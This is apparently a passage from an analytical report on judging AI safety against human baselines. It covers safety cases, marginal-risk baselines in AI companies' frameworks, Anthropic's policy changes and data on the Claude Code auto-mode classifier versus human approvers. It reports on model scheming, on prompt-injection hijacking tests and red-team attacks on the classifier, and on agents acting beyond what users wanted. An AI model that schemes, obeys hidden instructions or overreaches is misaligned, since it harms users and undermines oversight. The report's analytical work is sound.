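The process that does the least harm in total may still be worse for some people. Suppose driverless cars reduce road deaths in a city from 100 to 60 a year, but pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. Total deaths are below the human baseline, yet pedestrians have good reason to object, especially those who never use the cars. The German commission gives priority to protecting individuals, which is another reason against such a trade-off.

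A safety case can report harm separately for each group, to show whether some people gain safety at the expense of others. For example, the UK government reports that the robotaxi company Waymo claims 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than with human drivers, and 82% fewer involving cyclists or motorcyclists. If these figures are right, Waymo's passengers are not gaining safety at the expense of those groups.

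Replacing people also changes who is accountable. A company can question, retrain or dismiss an employee who approves a harmful action. When an AI reviewer approves one, its developer, the managers who chose it and the staff who audit it can each blame the others. British law will assign some responsibilities for self-driving vehicles in advance. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* explains that a vehicle that drives itself for a whole journey must have an operator, who is responsible for keeping it roadworthy and responding to incidents.

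Accountability is valuable partly because it gives people a reason to prevent harm. But the company's customers seem unlikely to accept four times as many harmful actions just to have an employee to blame. They would probably do better with the AI reviewer and a named manager who is accountable for its mistakes.

A manager should not decide alone how much risk from an AI agent is acceptable if other people bear that risk. If the agent deletes the company's own files, the company pays for the damage and so has a reason to buy an audit. But if it leaks customers' data, much of the harm falls on the customers, and the company may be too ready to conclude that an agent safer than its employees is safe enough.

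### The case for stricter criteria

A further objection to relying on a comparison with people comes from safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because planes don't crash in tests. They don't discuss the human baseline directly, but their point applies to it. A comparison shows that the AI did better than people in the cases tested, but it doesn't show why, so it gives little reason to expect the same result in different conditions.

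Feakins and colleagues want developers to look for hazards from the start, remove those they can, reduce the others and document what remains. One of their examples is *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method could reduce it from over 10% to under 1%. Under a strict safety case, the developer would have to justify accepting the remaining risk, and it would not be enough to point out that employees sometimes deceive their employers too.

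The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

In practice, AI companies may never produce *high-assurance* safety cases, which show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. For a highly capable model, a company might have to show both that the model isn't scheming and that a hostile government couldn't steal it, and either could take years. If its competitors carried on in the meantime, the company would be under great pressure to release the model anyway. It might argue that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead.

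This is a serious objection to relying on voluntary safety cases, but a weaker one to strict criteria in general. If no company can show that its model is safe enough, regulators have learned something important and could stop all the companies at once. But where nobody can enforce a strict criterion, Demsetz's argument applies to the criterion itself. The real alternative to a weak safety case may be no safety case, and a modest requirement that companies follow could then prevent more harm than a strict one they ignore.

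### Combining the three tests

These objections are reasons to add to the human baseline, not to drop it. A combined criterion would require a system to pass three tests:

- It does less total harm than the human process it replaces.
- It stays under an absolute risk limit, with separate limits for simultaneous failures and catastrophes.
- Its developer or operator has reduced the remaining risk as far as reasonably practicable.

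In the invented example, AI review passes the first test if the number of risky actions stays the same, but it gets under the limit of eight only with the audit.

The third test is whether the company should do still more. Suppose a second AI reviewer, from a different developer, would reduce the number of harmful actions from five to three per 1,000 risky ones. If the agent takes 10,000 risky actions a year and each harmful one costs £2,000 to put right, the second reviewer prevents 20 harmful actions and saves £40,000. It costs £100,000, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the company may refuse a safeguard only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. If the regulator interprets this as more than three times the benefit, the company must pay up to £120,000, so it has to buy the second reviewer. Under the human baseline alone, it would need neither the second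 reviewer nor the audit.

The combined criterion, though, can repeat the mistake that Demsetz criticised if it is applied rigidly. Suppose no audit is available. AI review exceeds the limit of eight, but the employees exceed it by much more, and rejecting the AI would leave them doing the reviews. A regulator could make an exception when the existing process also exceeds the limit, and allow the AI on condition that the company meets the limit by a set date. This exception should not cover new dangers that the AI introduces, because rejecting the AI would avoid those.

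Catastrophes are the hardest case. No practical amount of testing can confirm that a risk is below one in ten million per year, so the company has to rely on arguments about why the system could not or would not cause a catastrophe. It is also hard to say what reducing the risk "as far as reasonably practicable" means here. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to imply an infinitely severe risk. They think the test of gross disproportion helps, because it lets a company stop adding safeguards at some point. But if the harm were infinite, no safeguard would be too expensive, and the company could never stop. Somebody has to put a finite value on preventing a catastrophe or decide what chance of one is tolerable, and human error rates don't help with either.

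## What AI companies compare their systems with

For some risks, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon, no human process can serve as a baseline. AI companies instead compare their systems with the world before recent AI, their own previous models and their competitors' models. They set out these comparisons in *safety frameworks*, which explain in advance how a company will assess and limit severe risks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted 13 organisations that had published one by October 2025. When failures are more frequent, companies can measure how people perform, as Anthropic did in 2026 before an AI system took over most of the job of approving its coding agent's actions.

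### Baselines for severe risks

Marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two kinds. A *pre-AI* baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

In an invented example, someone attempting a certain cyberattack has a 2% chance of success with 2023 technology (the pre-AI baseline), 6% with the best model now on the market (the post-AI baseline) and 6.2% with a new model. The new model's increase is 0.2 percentage points over the post-AI baseline and 4.2 over the pre-AI baseline. A board that sees only the smaller figure may not realise that the attack is about three times as likely to succeed as it was in 2023.

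Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' policies and found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. If a company reports that its model adds little marginal risk, readers may not know whether the model is nearly harmless or just no worse than other dangerous models.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses several baselines in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The policy includes a threshold for models that could help create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

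Anthropic compares each new model with its own earlier ones to decide whether the release needs a new risk analysis outside the regular schedule. It must publish one if the model is significantly more capable than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, relies on a similar comparison. Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions), and found no new worrying behaviour of this kind. The comparison saves work, but if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it may be wrong about Opus 5 too.

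The policy also refers to human performance, but as a warning sign. A model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and it then needs more safeguards. For a driverless car, by contrast, matching a careful driver may be enough to pass its safety test.

### Competitors as the baseline

Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table summarises the frameworks as of October 2025.

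| Company | How competitors' models could affect its decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer's highly capable model lacked comparable ones, provided this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm |
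| Google DeepMind | It could adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model reached its "critical" threshold only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, possibly including other models |

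OpenAI's conditions were that it would announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind had gone further in February 2025, when it wrote that following its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September.

If an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, strict safeguards may slow a company down and lose it customers without preventing much harm. But suppose five companies offer equally capable models, any one of which is enough for a certain attack, and together they raise the yearly chance of that attack from zero to 1%. Each company can truthfully call its marginal risk negligible, because withdrawing its model alone would change almost nothing, even though withdrawing all five would remove the whole risk. Meta's test has the same weakness, because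 an attack that either of two models makes possible would still be possible if only one were withdrawn. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

They also doubt that a company could make the comparison reliably. It would have to know what a competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work, and some of that information is secret. Companies struggle to answer these questions even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

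Even a correct comparison may not justify weaker safeguards. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people who use unsafe models, so a second unsafe model adds to them. An attacker might also combine two models with different strengths. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The French transport rules, for example, do not allow comparison with an unsafe system.

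### How small increases add up

Suppose a company approves each new model as long as it is at most 5% riskier than the last. If every release uses the full allowance, the risk after n releases is

1.05<sup>n</sup> × the original risk.

If each release is 5% riskier than the one before, ten releases increase the risk by 63% and twenty increase it by 165%, though no single step looks reckless. A company whose tests cannot detect a difference that small could honestly report twenty times in a row that it had found no change.

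Risk can grow faster when companies compare themselves with each other. Five companies that each release four models a year make twenty releases in a year, which would take one of them five years alone. If companies accept 5% more risk in each release than in the riskiest model so far, the most dangerous model could be 165% riskier after a year. Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" effect. They also warn of a sudden version, in which one company lowers its safeguards and many others immediately follow.

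A fixed date prevents the compounding because earlier increases in risk do not become part of the baseline. If no model may be more than 5% riskier than 2023 technology, and the first release is already 5% riskier, the second may not add any risk. The company can then release a more capable model only if it improves the safeguards enough to offset the added risk.

Using 2023 technology as a fixed baseline has several drawbacks. What people could do with that technology becomes harder to measure each year. Researchers can ask a control group to work without recent AI, but its members may have learned from AI before the experiment, or may have forgotten how to work without it. A company may also have to withhold a useful model when an equally dangerous one is free to download. Society's defences change too, so if software has become much harder to attack since 2023, a model that gives attackers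 more help may still do less damage than the comparison suggests.

A fixed baseline date also does not limit the total risk from all companies. If ten companies each add 5% of the 2023 risk through separate accidents, the total rises by 50%. For a danger that barely existed in 2023, such as an AI agent that sabotages its developer's safety research, a 5% allowance would permit almost no risk, so a company would need an absolute limit instead.

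The 2023 baseline is probably best for measuring how much danger AI has added, and the baseline of today's models for measuring how much of that danger one company could prevent by withholding its own model. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

### Anthropic gives up a promise

Anthropic's policy used to promise an absolute standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that an "escape clause" in a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Many readers had still taken the promise as binding.

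In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what other companies do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers protect their models against theft even by well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security but does not guarantee that level of protection. It kept its existing safeguards in place. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as the latest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

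Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months. In each report, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

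However, reporting a risk does not limit it. The policy sets no level of risk at which Anthropic must stop regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic now decides whether a risk is acceptable by making its own judgement about costs and benefits.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* uses "absolute" in an unusual sense, to mean the risk that would exist if every AI developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This solves the problem in the example of the five companies, because none of them could call its risk negligible if it had to assume that the other four behaved the same way.

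The policy has extra rules for arguments about marginal risk. They apply when Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but wants to continue partly because its own models add little to that risk. Anthropic must then publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision and inform the board and the trust afterwards.

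These rules limit the use of the competitor baseline, but they apply only if Anthropic first concludes that the absolute risk is high. Its February report rated all four risks it covered as low or very low, so it did not need the marginal argument. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on AI that automates research and found that it did not adequately support its rating of "very low". The risk may still have been very low. But if Anthropic underestimates an absolute risk, the board and the trust may never have to vote on the marginal argument.

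In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the next report, from August 2026, for covering both absolute and marginal risk and for disclosing embarrassing mistakes. He was less impressed by the report's conclusion that Anthropic's continued work passes a cost-benefit test, because he thinks the company cannot be objective about that.

### Should one company hold back alone?

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective-action problem, since the risk to society depends on several developers. If one paused to put safeguards in place while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

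Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the new policy. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had been slow to regulate. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

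Williams and Freund agree that the collective-action problem is real, but they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have credibly signaled that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have spurred others to act. Admitting to unacceptable risk in a report and then defending the release would have less effect. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. In the meantime, the company could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability.

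Williams and Freund still came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. The old exception gave Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a stronger promise it would not keep, and they value the new reports. But they worry that other companies will weaken their promises too, without publishing more in return.

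The new policy also changes Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic previously promised strict safeguards for future models, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now promises less by default and will do more in certain circumstances. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay further work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards. It makes no such promise for when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which is the situation it fears.

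Another weakness of the argument is that Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", when its own work affects how dangerous those systems are. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, competitors train their models on the output of Anthropic's, use Claude to develop AI, and benefit from the investment that Anthropic's success attracts. The proper baseline is what competitors would do if Anthropic held back. If that would be less dangerous than what they do now, which is possible, Anthropic's marginal risk is larger than a comparison with their current behavior suggests.

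Anthropic has since shown that it can do some things alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But Anthropic had begun giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A short delay is much easier for a company to bear than the indefinite pause that the old policy implied, so this does not prove that Anthropic could have kept its promise, but it weakens any claim that a company can't slow down unless its competitors do too.

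### Who should approve an agent's commands?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, uses an AI agent that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before doing so. In *auto mode*, an AI system called a *classifier* makes most of these decisions instead, by sorting actions into safe and dangerous. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026. Users can switch back to manual approval, and Claude Code switches back itself if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

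This real case is close to the invented example of the AI reviewer, but the people in it performed far worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer might approve just as many. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they examined plans more closely, although people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

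Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

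The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's performance stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Both therefore blocked the same 137 commands. These figures show what would have happened if each command had needed approval from both.

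| Arrangement | Dangerous commands let through, out of 1,053 | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,053 | 1,000 |
| Manual review | 910 | 864 |
| Classifier | 116 | 110 |
| Classifier and manual review | 110 | 104 |
| Zero-failure standard | 0 | 0 |

The experiment had no group without review. The first row simply assumes that nothing would have stopped the commands.

### Compared with manual review

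The classifier let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Auto mode also leads people to use the agent more. Among companies on Team and Enterprise plans that adopted it, users submitted about 25% more code changes. This extra use seems unlikely to cancel out the benefit, because the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the classifier let through as many as the testers did.

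The testers may have performed differently from ordinary users. They had no files of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Neither effect seems likely to explain the whole difference, since the testers would have had to block more than six times as many commands to match the classifier.

But 13.6% is a very low standard. A classifier that missed four out of five dangerous commands would still have beaten the testers. The comparison shows that the classifier is much better than people who approve requests all day, but not that missing 11% is good enough.

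It also doesn't show how the classifier compares with people who review commands carefully. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went further than its user wanted. Anthropic wrote that whether this was acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". It considered the classifier a big improvement for people who let the agent act without any checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. Because there were only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 27%. The sample also leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed at the time or afterwards.

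The August experiment suggests that few users are careful reviewers, so typical manual approval is a more realistic baseline for the default setting than careful review. For the few who are, auto mode could be less safe than manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they did. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety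 systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if serious harm were just as common.

### Compared with no review

For some users, the real alternative to auto mode was partial manual review or none. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. Making auto mode the default can add oversight for these users by introducing an automatic check, but it removes a human check for others.

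Anthropic does not report how many dangerous commands the classifier stops among people who previously had no checks. In a different test that Anthropic commissioned, the company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% even with the checks switched off, so the test could show little benefit from the classifier.

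In the same test, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model with its own automatic review. Auto mode looked excellent by comparison, but most of the difference must come from the models. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of its automatic review, which could change the result.

### Compared with zero failures

The classifier still let through 116 dangerous commands in the experiment, or about one in nine. To reduce such failures, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, to design attacks that would expose the classifier's weaknesses. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so the gain did not come only from fixing known examples. Anthropic warns that these attacks were unusually malicious and that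 7% is not an estimate of how often the classifier fails in normal use.

Adding the testers back as a second check would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%. But the experiment compared the classifier with the existing form of human review, in which people have to approve every command, and this may be far from the best form. Reviewers who saw only a few doubtful cases might do much better, especially since testers did better early in their sessions.

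A strict standard should also count the harmless actions that the classifier blocks, because a classifier that blocked everything would stop every dangerous command. Anthropic reported in its earlier post that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees. The August post gives no comparable figure for the experiment, so readers cannot tell whether the later classifier caught more dangerous commands by also blocking more harmless actions.

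### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic benefits if auto mode looks safe. In auto mode, the agent can work for hours without waiting for a person, which makes Anthropic's models more useful and probably leads customers to use them more. Anthropic also chose which comparisons to publish and paid for the outside tests. But it gave up some revenue when it stopped charging users on the affected plans for running the classifier.

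A large difference between people and the classifier is hard to dismiss as bias, but an independent experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly assign developers working on their own projects to manual approval, auto mode or a form of human review that interrupts them less often. They could then measure how much harm each arrangement prevents and how much work it delays.

The results may not hold for other products either. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but the data it had published came only from Claude Code. People who use other apps may see fewer requests and read them more carefully, or they may know too little about computers to recognise a dangerous one. The human baseline for those apps could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

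## What reference points predict about adopting and keeping oversight

Anthropic's figures on manual approval gave it a good reason to change how Claude Code checks dangerous commands. But companies don't choose oversight by its performance alone. The oversight they already have may influence them too, and so may the competitors they compare themselves with. Research on reference points and related biases suggests five predictions about companies that build or use AI:

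1. They resist a new safeguard because its cost feels like a loss, but defend the same safeguard once they are used to it.
2. They tend to keep whatever oversight applies by default.
3. They see harm as worse if it follows the removal of a safeguard than if the safeguard never existed.
4. They value further safeguards less once an AI system beats the human baseline.
5. They take more risk when they are behind a competitor or a goal.

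Most of the evidence comes from other subjects, such as highway budgets, insecticides and radio stations, so it is a better guide to whether companies will lean toward or away from oversight than to how strongly.

### New safeguards and old ones

In the invented example, an audit of the AI reviewer prevents five harmful actions per 1,000. A company that adds the audit gains safety and loses money, while a company that drops it loses safety and gains money. If losses weigh more than gains, a company will add the audit only if it is cheap, and will drop an audit it already has only if it is expensive.

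The value function shows how wide the gap could be. Let c be the cost of the audit, measured in harmful actions, so that a manager without loss aversion would pay for the audit whenever c is below five. With Tversky and Kahneman's figures, a manager adds the audit only if

5<sup>0.88</sup> > 2.25 × c<sup>0.88</sup>, or c < 2.0,

and drops an existing audit only if

c<sup>0.88</sup> > 2.25 × 5<sup>0.88</sup>, or c > 12.6.

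Between 2.0 and 12.6, a company sticks with its current practice, whether or not that includes an audit. With Walasek and colleagues' lower estimate of loss aversion, the range narrows to 3.7–6.8.

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reports the classic experiments, in which 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA, made hypothetical decisions. In one, a highway safety commission had to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. When the question mentioned no existing budget, 18% of students chose to spend 70% on cars and 30% on roads. The share choosing that split was 52% when the commission already used it and 16% when the commission used a different one.

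Using all their questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option that half of people would choose if neither option were the status quo gets 59% support when it is the status quo and 41% when it is the alternative. If that held for the audit, a board with no strong view would usually keep an existing audit and decline a new one.

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. The highway budget question produced the strongest bias. Every split of the budget was more popular as the status quo than as an alternative, and the smallest effect was about as large as the difference between 29% and 50%. But people choosing the colour of a new car showed little or no bias. Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the colour costs nothing and has no uncertain consequences. Changing an AI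 system's oversight usually has costs and uncertain consequences, so it probably resembles the budget decision more than the choice of car colour.

The students and the later participants divided a fixed sum between two kinds of safety. Their answers show an attachment to the existing arrangement, which could just as well be one with no audit.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser used another question to measure this attachment in rent. Students imagined running a consulting firm in either an older office or a newer, more convenient one, and could move to the other at the new landlord's expense. Those in the older office would pay about 10% more rent to move, while those in the newer one wanted a 22% cut. The second figure is about 2.2 times the first, much closer to the ratio implied by the lower estimate of loss aversion (1.8) than to the ratio implied by Tversky and Kahneman's (6.3).

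The gap can be larger for safety. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) asked consumers about a $10 insecticide that caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles. People without young children would pay an average of $3.78 more to eliminate both risks. But 77% refused to buy the product at any price if it caused one additional injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles.

This is an extreme case of the *endowment effect*. People often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, as Thaler explains in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014) combined 338 estimates of this gap and found that, on average, people demanded about 3.3 times what they would pay. The gap was larger for health and safety than for ordinary goods.

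Some of the people who refused the insecticide may have reasoned that a manufacturer willing to make its product more dangerous should not be trusted. They were also judging a risk to themselves, whereas an AI company that drops a safeguard often saves money by putting others at risk. The insecticide study is therefore better evidence of how customers would react than of what the company would do.

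Governments treat old and new differently too. In *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (1983), the lawyer Peter Huber described how American regulators required proof of safety in advance for new products and factories, but usually let existing ones continue until someone showed that they were dangerous. One good reason for this is that designing safety into a new factory costs less than rebuilding an old one. But Huber warned that strict rules for new risks can keep larger old ones in place. The tendency to favor what already exists therefore protects established hazards as well as established safeguards. For example, a regulator might demand a thorough safety case for the AI reviewer and never ask how many harmful actions the employees let through.

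The prediction would be wrong if companies dropped existing safeguards about as readily as they declined new ones with the same costs and benefits. A fair test would have to exclude setup costs, which give companies a reason unrelated to reference points to keep safeguards they have already paid for.

### What happens when nobody decides

A *default* is the option that takes effect if nobody makes a choice. It is usually the status quo, but not always. If a board approves an audit for one year only, the audit is the status quo during that year, but the default is for it to end.

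*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies and found that making an option the default shifted choices towards it by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, between a medium and a large effect. The effect varied widely across studies, and a few found none. A default saves effort and can look like a recommendation, and people may come to feel they already own it.

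Xiao and colleagues describe an example from car insurance. Drivers in Pennsylvania started with the full right to sue and could pay less if they gave up part of it, and 75% kept the full right. Drivers in New Jersey started with a limited right and could pay more for the full one, and 20% did. The two states may have differed in other ways, but drivers' preferences are unlikely to explain a gap of 55 percentage points.

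Defaults may also determine how much oversight a company has. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to act as a water commissioner and divide a limited supply between a town and its farmers. Students gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when the previous figure was 300,000. The old figure influenced them even though they had plenty of information about how much water each side needed and clearly used it. Similarly, an audit that starts by rechecking 1% of the AI reviewer's decisions may stay close to 1% just because it started there.

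That is a particular problem for AI, because the systems change quickly. In another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, students leased aircraft for an airline in each of two years. They could change the fleet for free, and the economic forecast switched from good to bad or from bad to good, but 79% of one group and 86% of the other chose the same fleet both times. There were only 51 students, and some may have thought one fleet suited both forecasts. Still, a company could likewise set its oversight for a weak model and leave it unchanged for a much more capable one.

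Effort affects what people use even when they can choose freely. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* reports an experiment in which people looked for information on UK government web pages. When a chatbot took up a whole page, 53% of people used it, compared with 26% and 31% when it sat in a smaller box. Staff may likewise ignore an optional safety check that they have to look for.

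Claude Code is a partial counterexample to the tendency to keep defaults. Its permission checks were on by default, but a quarter of interactive sessions started with them switched off. People have a strong reason to change a default that interrupts them all day. They should be more likely to keep default oversight that runs in the background, such as an audit of past decisions.

An AI company could test this by switching background monitoring on for a random half of its business customers and leaving it off for the rest, with both groups free to change the setting. If the two groups did about the same amount of monitoring a year later, the prediction would be wrong.

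### Cancelling a safeguard or never having one

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. For example, two companies' AI agents might leak the same customer data after one company cancelled its audit to save money and the other considered an audit at the same price but decided against it. Many people would probably blame the first company more.

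In Ritov and Baron (1990), many participants were reluctant to give a child a vaccine that could itself cause death, even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child. They seem to have felt more responsible for a death from the vaccine than for one they failed to prevent.

A meta-analysis of 21 samples by Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) estimated an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements of blame and morality than for decisions, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. This is therefore better evidence of how the public would react to a cancelled safeguard than of whether managers would cancel it.

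Omission bias and status quo bias often have the same effect, because keeping things as they are usually means doing nothing, but Xiao and colleagues stress that they are distinct. Their effects differ when an audit ends automatically after a year. Status quo bias favours renewing the audit, but omission bias makes letting it expire feel more innocent than cancelling it. A company that wants less oversight could let an audit lapse, leave an auditor's job vacant or fail to extend a safeguard to its next model. If safeguards instead continue until someone ends them, a named person has to take responsibility for that decision.

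The same bias can discourage companies from adding a safeguard. A monitor that can shut down an AI agent will occasionally do so by mistake, perhaps while the agent is processing a hospital's payments. Managers may feel that they caused this harm by installing the monitor, much as parents might feel if a vaccine hurt their child. If managers don't install the monitor, the harm it would have prevented looks more like bad luck.

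It may be rational to blame a company more for cancelling an audit than for never starting one. The company that cancelled had probably seen what the audit caught, so it knew more about what it was giving up. Researchers could remove this difference by telling participants that all the companies had the same evidence, and varying only whether the company cancelled the audit, let it lapse or never started it. Equal blame in all three cases would be evidence against omission bias here.

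### After the AI beats people

An experiment by Cowgill and colleagues provides the best evidence that a favourable human baseline makes safeguards seem less valuable. Managers who saw the human figures gave the promised fairness work at most half as much weight as those who did not. The experiment measured support for adopting the algorithm, so it does not show how much the managers would have paid for safeguards after adopting it.

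If the prediction is right, a board would value the audit least when it is most likely to decide on it, which is when it considers adopting the AI reviewer. At that point the board is comparing the AI with the employees' 40 failures, so the audit's five fewer failures look like a small addition to a large gain. The audit would seem more worthwhile a year later, once ten failures are the status quo. Defaults could make the mistake last, because a company that starts without an audit may never reconsider. Boards could avoid this by setting a date for a second decision on the audit when they approve the AI.

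But an AI that outperforms people could also lead a company to buy *more* oversight. The company will probably give the AI more work and so have more to lose if it fails. An audit may also look cheap beside the salaries the company no longer pays. A company that saves £500,000 a year on reviewers may readily buy a £50,000 audit that it would have rejected as an extra cost on top of their salaries.

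The prediction would be wrong if, with the AI reviewer already in use, managers who knew about the employees' 40 failures were willing to pay as much for the audit as managers who saw only the AI's figures.

### How well do people oversee AI?

Companies and regulators often describe human review as if the reviewers were attentive and independent, which is an ideal, like the zero-failure standard. If we should compare AI systems with what people actually do, we should also judge human safeguards by what reviewers actually do.

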